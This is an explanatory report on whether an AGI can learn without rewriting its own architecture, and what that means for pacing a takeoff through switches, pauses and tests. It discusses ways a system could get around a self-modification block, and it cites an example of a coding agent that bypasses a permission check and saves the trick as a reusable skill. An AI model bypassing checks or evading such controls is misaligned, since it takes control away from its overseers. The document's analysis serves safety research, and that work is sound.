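# Does an AGI need to rewrite its own architecture in order to learn, and what follows for a safe takeoff?

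## The question and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and perform about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person. Such a system could become more capable by learning from experience, which changes what it knows or can do but leaves its rules for learning as they were. It could also modify itself, rewriting those rules or the structure they work on. The difference matters in practice to anyone who expects AGI to pass the human level. If a system can keep learning with self-modification switched off, people might decide when each redesign happens, and so control how fast the system moves through the human level and past it. If it can't, they can only choose between a system that is changing its own design and one that doesn't learn.

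A chess program can illustrate the difference between learning and rewriting the method of learning. Suppose the program is a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights, and that a fixed procedure adjusts the weights after each game to favor the moves that won. After a million games the program plays far better, but the procedure is still the one its programmers wrote. Now suppose the program devises a better procedure and overwrites the original with it. It then learns from its next million games by a method that no person wrote. If the new method also makes the program better at devising methods, it may soon rewrite the procedure again.

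A system's architecture consists of its parts, their connections, and the rules by which it updates itself, but not what it has learned. Self-modification is a change the system makes to its own architecture. Learning may depend on self-modification more in some designs than in others, and blocking self-modification would show how much. The two are loosely coupled if learning then continues much as before, and tightly coupled if it slows drastically or stops.

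People learn without rewriting their own cognitive architecture. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length study of how to design a benevolent AI, illustrated this with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores memories. Human genes hold a limited amount of information for wiring the hippocampus, but it encodes a lifetime of memories. Yudkowsky therefore describes cognitive content as open-ended and cognitive architecture as bounded.

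The usual definitions of AGI don't settle whether it could work the same way. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, require an AGI to perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. The preface to the book *Artificial General Intelligence* lists a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, skill at a variety of complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. The second definition includes learning explicitly, and the first implies it, since nobody can program a system in advance for a domain that is new to it. Neither mentions a system rewriting its own architecture. Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute part of the commercial appeal of AGI to the prospect of a system that learns many kinds of tasks without extensive re-engineering. They mean re-engineering by people, though, and a system might avoid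 the need for that by re-engineering itself.

### Seed AI and the fast takeoff

The worry is about the pace of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A hard, or fast, takeoff takes hours to weeks, and a soft, or slow, one takes years. A takeoff might be hard because of recursive self-improvement, which is improvement that also makes the system, or the process that builds it, better at making further improvements. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, the AGI developer Ben Goertzel traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which smarter machines make machines that are smarter still.

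Self-modification and recursive self-improvement overlap but are not the same. A program could rewrite one of its rules, perform slightly better, and find nothing further to improve. Engineers could also use each AI to help build a better successor, which would be recursive improvement even if no system changed its own code.

Yudkowsky's 2001 paper described a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. The entry *Seed AI* on the discussion site LessWrong, which credits Yudkowsky with the term, defines it more narrowly as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention, probably from a very modest start. By 2015, there was enough literature on the idea for Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* to survey the types of self-improving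 software and the limits that computation may place on them.

Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then reaches extreme levels of technology as fast as the physical steps allow. He considered an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely outcome, but he also assumed it as a precaution. A cautious accountant for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much. Similarly, a cautious forecaster of AI assumes that self-enhancement is slow and needs human help, that takeoff starts only near human-level intelligence and lasts months or years, and that someone can always shut down the first version. The designer of a safe AI has to assume that the system changes its architecture quickly and on its own initiative, that takeoff can begin in a self-modifying system with no general intelligence, that superintelligence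 arrives within weeks or hours, and that nobody gets a second try.

In the paper, Yudkowsky argued that the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own source code, not on how much of the safety work is finished. The longer AI takes to arrive, the more computing power will be available, and the less intelligent a system will need to be to take off. A project might therefore have a system ready to take off when its safety work is only half done. For that case, the paper proposes a "controlled ascent", a temporary halt to self-improvement while the programmers catch up.

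Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so the 2001 paper is good evidence of how the question arose but not of his later views.

The fear of a sudden jump did not depend on that one paper, or on self-modification alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three routes to such a jump. AGIs might cross a threshold of intelligence beyond which they improve their own software faster and faster, a conceptual breakthrough might let them run on far less hardware, or AGIs on fast hardware might develop even faster hardware. Blocking self-modification addresses only the software route. Drawing on work by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that a rational agent will try to improve itself as a means to almost any goal, even if nobody intended it to.

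### Goertzel and Pitt's fourth recommendation

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (*Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2012), Goertzel and Pitt start from the view that nobody can guarantee good behavior in an advanced AGI, so the sensible aim is to improve the odds. The fourth of their nine recommendations is to keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement fairly slow and to involve people heavily in them. They take their examples from OpenCog, the open-source AGI project they were both working on.

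The section on that recommendation begins by explaining that an AGI that understands its own source code, and the algorithms behind its intelligence, may be able to improve them, which would make it smarter and so better at improving them further. Extra hardware could add to the effect, as could moving to new kinds of hardware that the AGI invents. Goertzel and Pitt decline to say how realistic the extreme versions are. They call analogies with nuclear chain reactions "more poetic than scientific", because nobody has experimented with this sort of process, and it may hit bottlenecks or speed up in ways that are not yet clear. This is much more guarded than the 2001 forecast.

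Goertzel and Pitt's remedy is to have the AGI do as little of its self-improvement as possible "in isolation". They presume that an AGI is less likely to veer off in an unwanted and unpredictable direction if it interacts with human minds and other AGIs while it modifies itself. It will do this only if its builders give it a strong built-in motive to consult others about its self-modifications. Goertzel and Pitt accept that this may slow progress. In a note, they observe that their approach is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", the proposal to confine an AGI in a tightly controlled environment with little outside contact.

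The section does not separate learning from self-modification. It never mentions learning, and it proposes no switch, halt, or level of ability at which the rewriting should stop. The AGI keeps modifying itself throughout, but with others instead of alone. The brake is unusual because it is the AGI's own wish to consult, whereas people would control a switch. If a rewrite can alter the AGI's motives, it could remove that wish.

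Other parts of the paper come closer to separating learning from self-modification. Writing about ethical teaching, Goertzel and Pitt remark that AGI systems are learning systems "by definition". Later they suggest an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human intelligence that would police the world against premature AGI and would have "no taste for radical self-modification". If both remarks hold, the Nanny would learn while leaving most of its own architecture alone. Goertzel and Pitt see no reason in principle why the plan could not succeed, but they worry about how such a system could come to power ethically and whether it might behave unpredictably. They also say it is unclear whether it would be easier to build than a dramatically self-improving system. They assume, without arguing for it, that human-level intelligence does not require radical self-modification.

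Goertzel and Pitt favor a slow takeoff because, ideally, each advance in intelligence would leave people time to re-examine their ideas about AGI ethics in the light of new data and to revise the designs. They suggest that one way to get that time is to start serious AGI work early, because the same concepts take longer to develop with older hardware and tools. Yudkowsky's point about unused computing power supports the same conclusion, though he used it to argue for a halt.

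More recently, the dispute about pace has reached the companies that build AI. Goertzel sees coding agents that help build their successors as an early stage of recursive self-improvement, and he contrasts two responses to it. Anthropic wants to preserve the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, while OpenAI wants to press on and ensure that defensive capabilities grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel, who is building a decentralized rival to both companies' systems and so has a stake, thinks both positions are shallow. He argues that outsiders can verify a pause only if capability depends on large training runs they can monitor. Such a pause would stop the work of whole laboratories, whereas blocking self-modification would stop only one process inside one system.

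### The pacing argument

These writers supply parts of a case for doing that. Together, the parts form an argument with five premises, referred to here as the pacing argument. It is a reconstruction, and no single writer should be assumed to endorse all of it.

1. An early AGI can go on learning with self-modification switched off.
2. Learning alone then raises its capability slowly enough for people to follow.
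3. The switch holds for as long as people need it to.
4. What people test during the pause stays true after the next change.
5. No other process redesigns the system in the meantime.

Therefore people can pace progress through the human level and beyond it.

The argument describes a cycle in which the builders switch off self-modification at some level of ability, perhaps well below human level. The system keeps learning and working while they study it. Once satisfied, they allow a round of self-modification, switch it off again and study the new version. Capability then rises in steps, and people decide how long each step lasts.

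The conclusion about pace does not strictly depend on premise 4. People could control the timing of every redesign even if nothing they learned about the system still applied after the next one. The premise belongs in the argument because almost everyone who wants a slow takeoff wants it for the time to check the system and correct it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, with different consequences. If a system cannot learn without self-modification, switching self-modification off gives the builders a system that stays fixed while they examine it. But that system gains no ability, so everyone who wants a more capable one has a reason to switch self-modification back on. Learning can also depend only partly on self-modification, in which case a system without it might keep learning facts but lose the capacity to acquire new kinds of skill.

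If learning instead continues and is fast, the builders have blocked the wrong process. A system with a fixed architecture could go from below human level to far above it through study and practice alone, and the pause would give people little extra time.

A switch can fail because the system finds a way around it, or because its owners give in to pressure and turn self-modification back on. Either way, the people who planned the pause no longer decide when it ends. Keeping self-modification off for ten years of research is much harder than keeping it off for a weekend of tests.

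If test results no longer apply after an AGI is redesigned, people can still control the speed of takeoff, but they lose most of the benefit of that control. After every redesign they have a system they have not examined, and they can infer little about it from the evidence they gathered on the old version.

Premise 5 covers ways the architecture could keep improving at full speed even with a switch that works perfectly and stays off. Human engineers or other AIs may redesign the system, or the system may help design a successor without changing its own code.

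## Telling learning apart from self-modification

Builders who want to switch off self-modification have to know which changes to block. Some notation helps to state the boundary. Let θ stand for what a system has learned, A for its parts and their connections, and U for the rule by which it updates itself. U belongs to the architecture in the broad sense, but it gets its own letter because so much depends on whether it changes. If Dₜ is the system's experience in round t, learning is

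θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ), while A and U stay the same.

In the chess program, θ is the set of weights, A is the layout of the network, and U is the procedure that adjusts the weights after each game. Self-modification is a step in which the system replaces A or U:

(Aₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = R(θₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ, Dₜ)

Here R is whatever process inside the system revises its design. If an engineer installs a better U, the design changes, but the system has not modified itself.

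Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use almost the same pair of equations for robots. Their "improver" replaces U and covers all the procedures that select experience, construct feedback, produce updates and accept changes. A robot that keeps failing to grasp an object is learning if it adjusts its movements based on the failed attempts. If it also detects that its data contain too few examples of slipping, changes how it collects data, and keeps using the new method in later training, it has revised the improver.

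In Yudkowsky's 2001 contrast between open-ended content and bounded architecture, θ is the content, and A and U are the architecture, which evolution or a designer has to supply. Yudkowsky drew the contrast to show programmers where to put their effort. He classed an AI's particular moral decisions as content, and its ability and desire to learn what is right as architecture. Programmers could never list every correct decision, but a finite design might let an AI learn any number of them.

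The contrast is about how much information there is and where it comes from. It doesn't imply that the architecture is fixed, and the AI in that paper rewrites its own. The contrast is also a poor test of whether a given change is learning, because a system can store a new method of learning in its open-ended memory. The paper proposes an alarm that counts "self-improvements" without separating learning from self-modification. The count includes creating a heuristic, adjusting a parameter and making a discovery. After the alarm stops deliberate self-improvement, it lets the count rise by another 1,000 before shutting the system down, because automatic learning might still add to it.

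### Hard cases

Ordinary weight updates are the easiest case to classify. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, cite the perceptron, an early neural network, and Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Feedback improved the behavior of both, while their architectures and learning algorithms stayed fixed. The distinction is less clear when a model helps to train itself. Some language models grade their own answers and then train on the grades, so part of U depends on θ. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe that the grader then changes with every round of training, although the grading instructions and the training recipe do not.

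A language model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Its internal activity changes as it reads, and the effect disappears when the session ends. If θ includes this temporary state, the model is learning under a fixed rule that was produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Han and colleagues describe an example called RL², in which an outer training process encodes a fast learning algorithm in a network's weights. The network then learns within each trial by changing its internal state. Further training changes the weights, which are θ for the outer process, and so changes the fast learning algorithm, which is U within a single trial.

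It doesn't help to ask whether weights change during use. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe a network layer whose memory is itself a small model with weights W. Each incoming token (a word or part of one) triggers one training step:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(xₜ; Wₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token, ℓ measures how badly the small model reconstructs it, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. This is learning rather than self-modification, because the system updates its weights with every token it reads using a rule that never changes.

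Stored notes and skills are harder to classify. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in the same survey, gives a language model a file of problem-solving strategies that the model revises after each task. The model can add a note that a certain website requires a login, which is plain content. In the same file and in the same way, it can add a note to repeat every failed experiment before drawing a lesson from it, which changes how the system will learn from later tasks.

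Han and colleagues therefore classify a component by its use, not by whether it consists of weights, memory or code. A stored robot skill may encode a grasp or a schedule of experiments, and only the schedule belongs to the improver. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses a slightly different rule, assigning a component to the task system if the robot uses it while carrying out a task, and to the improvement procedure if its only use is to produce or judge lasting changes. The two rules give different results for a world model, which predicts the effects of actions, if the robot uses it both to plan movements and to generate practice data. Han and colleagues would count it in both systems, while under the second rule it belongs only to the task system. Counting it in both is safer for someone trying to block self-modification, because a change to that world model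 affects later learning.

An agent can change A or U without changing any weights by editing its scaffold code, the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. *Dalek* (2026) summarizes a simple example, STOP, in which a program that improves other programs receives its own code as input. Other scaffold edits may only reword the instructions for one type of task, which changes no more than a note would.

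A neural network can also learn its own update rule, U, which then consists of numbers, like θ. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-referential networks of 1993, which receive their errors or rewards as inputs and learn to change their own weights in response. This changes how the network learns without changing its source code.

Related methods differ in what they leave fixed. MAML learns starting weights that a fixed rule can adapt quickly, so it produces content. DiscoRL, one of several methods Luo and colleagues review, discovers an update rule by searching across many agents and environments, then applies it to tests that played no part in the search. The search procedure stays fixed. Whether DiscoRL counts as self-modification depends on what one counts as the system. An agent that receives the new rule did not write it, but the agent and the search together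 form a system that changes an update rule inside itself.

### A fixed program that runs a changing one

The most difficult case arises because a program at one level can be data at another, as Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) note in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. An interpreter, for example, is a program that takes another program as its data and runs it.

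Imagine a system whose source code is a short interpreter that nobody ever edits. Its memory holds a text, p, which is itself a program. In each round the interpreter runs p, gives it the latest experience and a copy of its own text, and stores the output as the new p:

pₜ₊₁ = run(pₜ, with inputs pₜ and Dₜ)

Now let θ be p and let U be "run". A and U never change, only θ does, so by the definition above this system only learns. But p can be any learning method. It might begin as the chess program's adjusting procedure and its weights, and after some games produce a text containing a different procedure. From then on the system learns by a new method, but an inspector comparing the source code with last year's copy would find no difference.

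The problem extends beyond interpreters, because we can redescribe any self-modifying system in this way. We can bundle its θ, A and U into a single package, θ*, and define a new update rule, U*, as "apply the rule inside the package to the whole package". U* never changes, even if the system replaces everything in the package every hour. The redescription also works in reverse. If we write the chess program's current weights into the statement of its update rule, every game changes the rule, and a simple learner counts as a system that constantly modifies itself. We can use the equations to separate learning from self-modification only after we choose which level of the system to describe.

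Thórisson and colleagues reach a similar point from engineering. They distinguish a system that composes programs from a fixed set of basic actions, one that also creates new basic actions, and one that changes the principles by which it does either. Some program must control each of these processes, and the series of controlling programs has to end at a level that does not change. Every self-modifying machine is therefore fixed at some level, if only in the instructions its hardware accepts. They don't count learning that only adjusts a program's parameters as self-programming, because it doesn't compose a program out of actions. They also warn that a system with more levels of self-programming is more flexible but less stable and harder to analyze.

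However we describe them, the chess program and the interpreter differ in which learning methods their changeable parts can express. The chess program's update procedure adjusts the weights as numbers and never follows them as instructions, so no setting of the weights could give the program a different learning method. The interpreter's text p can express any method that a computer can run. It is therefore more useful to ask which learning methods a system's changeable part can express, and whether experience actually moves the system from one to another, than to ask whether the system is "fixed". Current language models fall between the chess program and the interpreter. Their training procedure treats the weights as numbers, but a trained model follows written instructions, including instructions about how to learn and what to record.

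### The dispute between Goertzel and his critics

The argument about the word "self-modification" is older than these systems. In a 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky required a seed AI to understand the source code it rewrites. This condition is demanding because it excludes a system that finds a better learning rule by chance, without understanding it.

Goertzel used the term much more broadly. In February 2002 he proposed three grades of self-modification, with the human brain in the lowest. He wrote that the brain's low-level learning algorithms are fixed, but that it learns and modifies its high-level ones. The next grade was a brain that could add new neurotransmitters or change the electrical properties of its neurons, and the highest was a brain that could rebuild itself from the molecules up. Goertzel thought these varieties could be treated mathematically.

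In his reply, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) agreed that there was a division but labeled it differently. He called Goertzel's lowest grade "weak" self-improvement, which he identified with learning, and the two higher grades "strong" self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the process that makes the improvements acts from outside on a growing store of content and does not become more powerful itself. One of his examples was human culture, in which knowledge accumulates and makes further knowledge easier to get, but the hardware of human intelligence stays the same.

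Goertzel and Yudkowsky therefore agreed about what a brain does but disagreed about what to call it. A student who learns how to study has changed a high-level learning method. Goertzel counted this as self-modification, while Yudkowsky counted it as learning.

In a later online comment, Goertzel complained that people around the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, often abused the term. He wrote that nearly all learning involves some form of self-modification, and that separating the two "in a rigorous formal way is pretty tricky". He made the remark as an aside while arguing that the first human-level AGIs will not be smart enough to modify themselves into something vastly more intelligent.

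One critic replied that in discussions of AGI, self-modification means understanding the most fundamental architecture of one's own mind and deliberately improving it, which is different from learning or growing. Someone else had joked that toddlers self-modify into adults, and the critic's side answered that a child's brain grows along a preset course while the child learns particular tasks. Another participant accepted that the boundary is blurry but thought the point trivial.

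Goertzel was right on the formal question, as the interpreter shows. His critics also had a point, because a blurry boundary can still separate clear cases, and a chess program that adjusts its weights is very different from one that redesigns its own learning procedure. But their definition would be a bad guide to what a switch should block. A program could make random edits to its own update rule and keep those that raise its score. It would understand nothing about its architecture, but its way of learning might improve quickly. One participant in the discussion made a related objection, that "understanding" and "purpose" are helpful ideas for human-like agents but do not mark a natural boundary in general. The definition describes the system its defenders feared, but anyone trying to control the pace of a takeoff has to consider every change that speeds up later changes, however it comes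 about.

### Levels of self-improvement

Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of self-improving software describes three levels. At the lowest, which Yampolskiy calls self-modification, a program's code changes without improving the program, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. This report uses the term more broadly. At the next level, self-improvement, a program is optimized without changing its basic algorithm, and returns soon diminish. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs faster and then processes its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain would be zero. At the top level, recursive self-improvement, the whole algorithm can be replaced several times, and each version is better than the original at improving its successors. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large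 Language Models* (2026) applies the same three levels to recent systems and concluded in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the top one.

Yampolskiy's levels depend largely on results, so one often can't classify a change until its results are known. The 2026 surveys start with the mechanism. For Niu and colleagues, the defining criterion is whether a lasting change alters how the system produces its next improvement. A search program that repeatedly writes and tests solutions under fixed rules doesn't meet this criterion, however good its solutions become. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, also consider how long a change lasts, which parts of the system can change, and how much of the process runs without outside intervention. The table below shows how three of the classifications would sort the same changes.

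| Change | Yampolskiy | Han and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code looks different but works no better | Modification | No level | No level |
| Better answer on one task, with nothing kept | No level | L0: task-local adaptation | Local improvement |
| New weights, notes or skills that help on later tasks | Improvement | L1: persistent capability gain | Persistent adaptation |
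| Revised improvement procedure that later rounds use | Recursive only if it improves better | L2: inherited process revision | Recursive development |
| Revised procedure that a controlled test shows to be better | Recursive improvement | L3: verified improver gain | Recursive development |

Persistent adaptation can affect safety even when the improvement procedure stays fixed. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task, and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The agent then repeats the trick in later tasks, and a model trained on records of those tasks may learn it too.

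The new question still needs careful wording. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, calls a process recursive when accepted changes alter the operation that produces improvements, or the range of changes that operation can effectively search, and so alter which candidate changes come up later. This rightly excludes an agent that keeps repeating the same reflection prompt. But in many agents a language model proposes the changes, and almost anything that model learns will affect its later proposals. Read literally, Yang's definition runs into Goertzel's difficulty again, because it would count much ordinary learning as recursive self-improvement.

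Luo and colleagues avoid this by requiring an improved improver to produce a better version of itself than the one it started from. The new version must also beat what the same improver would have produced without the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs. They allow some outer recipe to stay fixed, so an unchanging interpreter is not a problem. Changing the code in every round isn't enough, since the changes may come from a designer or from a search that learns nothing from its past.

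An inherited revision can control later rounds of improvement without making the system any better at improving. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) credits Duan and colleagues with distinguishing structural recursion, in which an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, from effective recursion, in which that revision also yields better successors for a comparable budget. People also often mistake a stronger agent for a better method of improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a series of ever stronger agents does not show that the mechanism producing them has improved, because later generations may inherit the stronger agent and run the old procedure.

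A test for recursion is useful for the pacing argument because it picks out the changes that could compound, but it is too narrow. An agent could rewrite the part of its scaffold that plans its work and become much more capable at once, while leaving its improvement procedure unchanged. It would have changed A but not U. People who want to control each jump in capability would want to block this kind of self-modification, although it would not count as recursive in most of the 2026 surveys.

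### Measuring coupling

Even a perfect boundary would not show how much a system depends on what lies beyond it. That is a matter of coupling. The following simple measure is introduced here and does not come from the literature:

C = 1 − (gain with self-modification blocked ÷ gain with self-modification allowed)

To use it, researchers make two copies of a system, block one from modifying itself, and give both the same experience, amount of computation and tests. Suppose both copies start with 40 points on a 100-point test. After a month, the copy that may modify itself has 70 points and the blocked copy has 64. The gains are 30 and 24, so C = 1 − 24/30 = 0.2, which means that blocking self-modification reduced the system's progress by a fifth. A value of 0 would mean that blocking made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that the blocked copy had stopped learning.

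The most similar published experiment is what Luo and colleagues call a fixed-improver control, which keeps the original improver in place while the rest of the system improves. Any advantage that a system revising its improver has over this control shows how much those revisions contributed. Luo and colleagues want to prove that recursion helps, whereas the pacing argument depends on how much the system can still learn without it, but the same two runs would answer both questions.

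C can be low overall even when the blocked copy falls far behind in one type of ability. Suppose 20 of the 30 points came from new facts and 10 from new kinds of skill, and the blocked copy gained all 20 points for facts but only 4 for skills. C is still 0.2 overall, but it is 0 for facts and 0.6 for skills. A short trial can also understate C, since the benefits of self-modification may build up over time. If the blocked copy gains 6 more points in the second month and the other copy gains 24 more, the totals are 30 and 54, and C rises to about 0.44.

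C can also be negative. *Dalek* reports that STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with the language model GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so blocking self-modification would have helped in those cases. Self-modification also uses computing power that the system could have spent in other ways. *Dalek* cites a comparison under equal budgets in which automatic changes to the scaffold did not consistently beat giving an unchanged system more computing time on each problem. A trial that gave the self-modifying copy extra computing power would therefore overstate the coupling.

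C also doesn't measure speed, which is what the pacing argument's second premise is about. It is 0.2 whether the blocked copy took a month or an afternoon to gain its 24 points.

The result also depends on what the block covers. If builders lock the source code but leave the agent free to write notes about how to learn, the "blocked" copy can keep changing its learning method, and C comes out too low. If the block covers too much, C comes out too high. Luo and colleagues describe a test on simulated robot tasks in which agents with frozen weights kept code, tools and notes from one round to the next. With all of this material, one model succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts in the fourth to sixth rounds. With no information from earlier rounds, it succeeded in 3. This large effect does not measure coupling, because removing the files removed both what the agent had learned and any changes it had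 made to its own procedures. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to sort the entries in the files into those about the tasks and those about how to learn.

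## Systems that learn with a fixed architecture

The pacing argument starts from the premise that an early AGI can keep learning with self-modification switched off. The best evidence is that nearly all machine learning already works that way. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) describes the 2010s as a period when AI systems improved only through their weights, while the architecture, data, objective, update rule and code mostly stayed fixed. Models have since begun to write their own training data and grade their own answers, but in December 2025 Weston and Foerster still judged that AI that improves its own architecture and rewrites its own code was "in its infancy".

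### Learning under a rule that people wrote

A network with a single weight is enough to show how training works. Suppose the network has to predict a number from an input x, and its prediction is w × x, where w is the weight. In each round the network makes a prediction, and a formula measures the error. Calculus then gives the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise if w rose. The update rule moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

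w ← w − η × slope

With x = 2, a correct answer of 10, and a starting weight of 3, the network predicts 6. The squared error is 16, and its slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With η = 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 3.8, and the next prediction is 7.6. Another round brings the prediction to 8.56. After many rounds, w settles near 5 and the prediction near 10, while the rule for updating w stays the same.

A language model learns in this way with billions of weights. It reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that followed, the larger the error. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight by working backward from the output through the layers. Engineers often reduce η during training, on a schedule they write in advance. Later stages of training reward answers that people prefer or that pass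 an automatic check, which changes what counts as an error but not the layout of the network. No stage requires the model to have information about its own design.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep learning, reports that many people regard the resulting progress in reasoning, long tasks and programming as a substantive step toward AGI. This is strong support for the premise, since each system could learn a great deal under a fixed design. But people changed the architectures and training recipes between models, so the record doesn't show that any one design would have been enough for all of that progress.

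### Why most deployed models do not update themselves

Training usually ends before release, and the weights then stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers do update their models, but centrally and every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation.

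Continual updating also damages what a model already knows. Changes that help with a new task disturb weights that older abilities depend on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which successive rounds of fine-tuning reduced a model's domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more. In another benchmark, training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened the model's safety training. The obstacle may be temporary, because some of the apparent forgetting is recoverable and some training methods cause less of it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than training on supplied answers, because it tends to find the solution that changes the model's behavior least.

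Research systems have begun to update their weights during use. *CLaaS* (2026) learns from feedback on its work after deployment and rehearses earlier experiences to limit forgetting. TTRL has a model answer the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains the model on it. Both change the weights under a rule that people wrote, so they are examples of what the premise describes, systems that keep learning during use with a fixed architecture.

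*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent exception that is harder to classify. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a limited number of test runs. They blocked all the usual training methods, so the model had to work out by reasoning which weights to change. Many of its failed answers had run out of space, one after repeating the same sentence 549 times. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions, and smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

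The architecture stayed fixed, since each new block of numbers had to match the shape of the old one. But the update rule was now largely the model's own reasoning, which depends on its weights. In this experiment every session began from the original weights, so no edited model edited itself again. If one did, each change could affect how the model chose the next, and locking the source code wouldn't prevent this. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the method to an agent that acts in an environment, and reports improvement over repeated rounds without collapse.

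### What a model can learn with frozen weights

Even with frozen weights, a language model can learn from examples in its prompt, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a neat way to describe the effect. Within one block of the network, let a be the vector that reaches the next layer when the prompt contains only the question, a′ the vector when it also contains the examples, and W the weights of that next layer. Define a small change to the weights:

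ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², the changed weights without the examples give the same result as the original weights with them:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′

This change is only a second description of the same output, and the computer never makes it. Dherin and colleagues point out that the equation also holds for any prompt, and even for an untrained network. It therefore can't show on its own that a model has learned anything useful.

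Better evidence of that comes from small networks. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on many linear regression problems. The trained networks then handled new examples in the prompt much as gradient descent would, although their weights no longer changed. It is less clear whether large models work this way. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes rival explanations, including that the model infers which familiar kind of task the prompt contains, or that a few components carry a compact description of the task to the parts of the network that use it.

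A model does not retain what it learns from a prompt, so builders add a memory outside the weights. The agent in *Memento-Skills* retrieves a relevant skill from a library, applies it, and revises the library based on the result. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a test of a similar agent, which stored both verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 2.6 times as often in a single trial as a version with a fixed store of documents, and it solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

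Memory of this kind is easy to write and inspect, but Hou and colleagues note that recall from it is less reliable than from the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) finds that methods working through the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Of the methods compared, reinforcement learning on the weights handled changed facts best, although noisy rewards could disrupt it. A builder who froze the weights as an extra precaution would therefore give up some kinds of learning. The premise doesn't require freezing them, because it allows θ to change as long as A and U do not.

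### NARS

A system designed from the start for general intelligence can keep the same division. Pei Wang's team built a grammar, inference rules and a working cycle into NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), which acquires its beliefs and skills mostly from experience. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (Wang, Liu and Dougherty, 2018) calls the built-in part the meta-level and the acquired part the object level.

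NARS rests on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or computing time. Each belief therefore carries two numbers. If w is the amount of evidence for or against a statement, w⁺ the part in its favor, and k a constant, then

frequency = w⁺ / w  and  confidence = w / (w + k)

If k = 1 and nine of ten observed birds could fly, the belief that birds can fly has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. If 90 of 100 could fly, the frequency is the same, but the confidence is about 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief, which is why the system is called "non-axiomatic".

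The inference rules combine statements that share a term. From "robins are birds" and "birds can fly", NARS deduces that robins can fly. From "robins are birds" and "robins can fly", it infers that birds can fly, but with lower confidence, because one kind of bird is weak evidence about birds in general. Another rule merges evidence from separate sources, including conflicting evidence.

In each working cycle, NARS picks a concept, favoring those with high priority, and then picks a task and a belief within that concept. It applies whichever rule fits them, adjusts their priorities according to how useful they were, and stores or reports the result. Experience changes its priorities, its beliefs and how it solves a problem, so it may process the same question differently the second time. The rules and the cycle stay as its designers wrote them.

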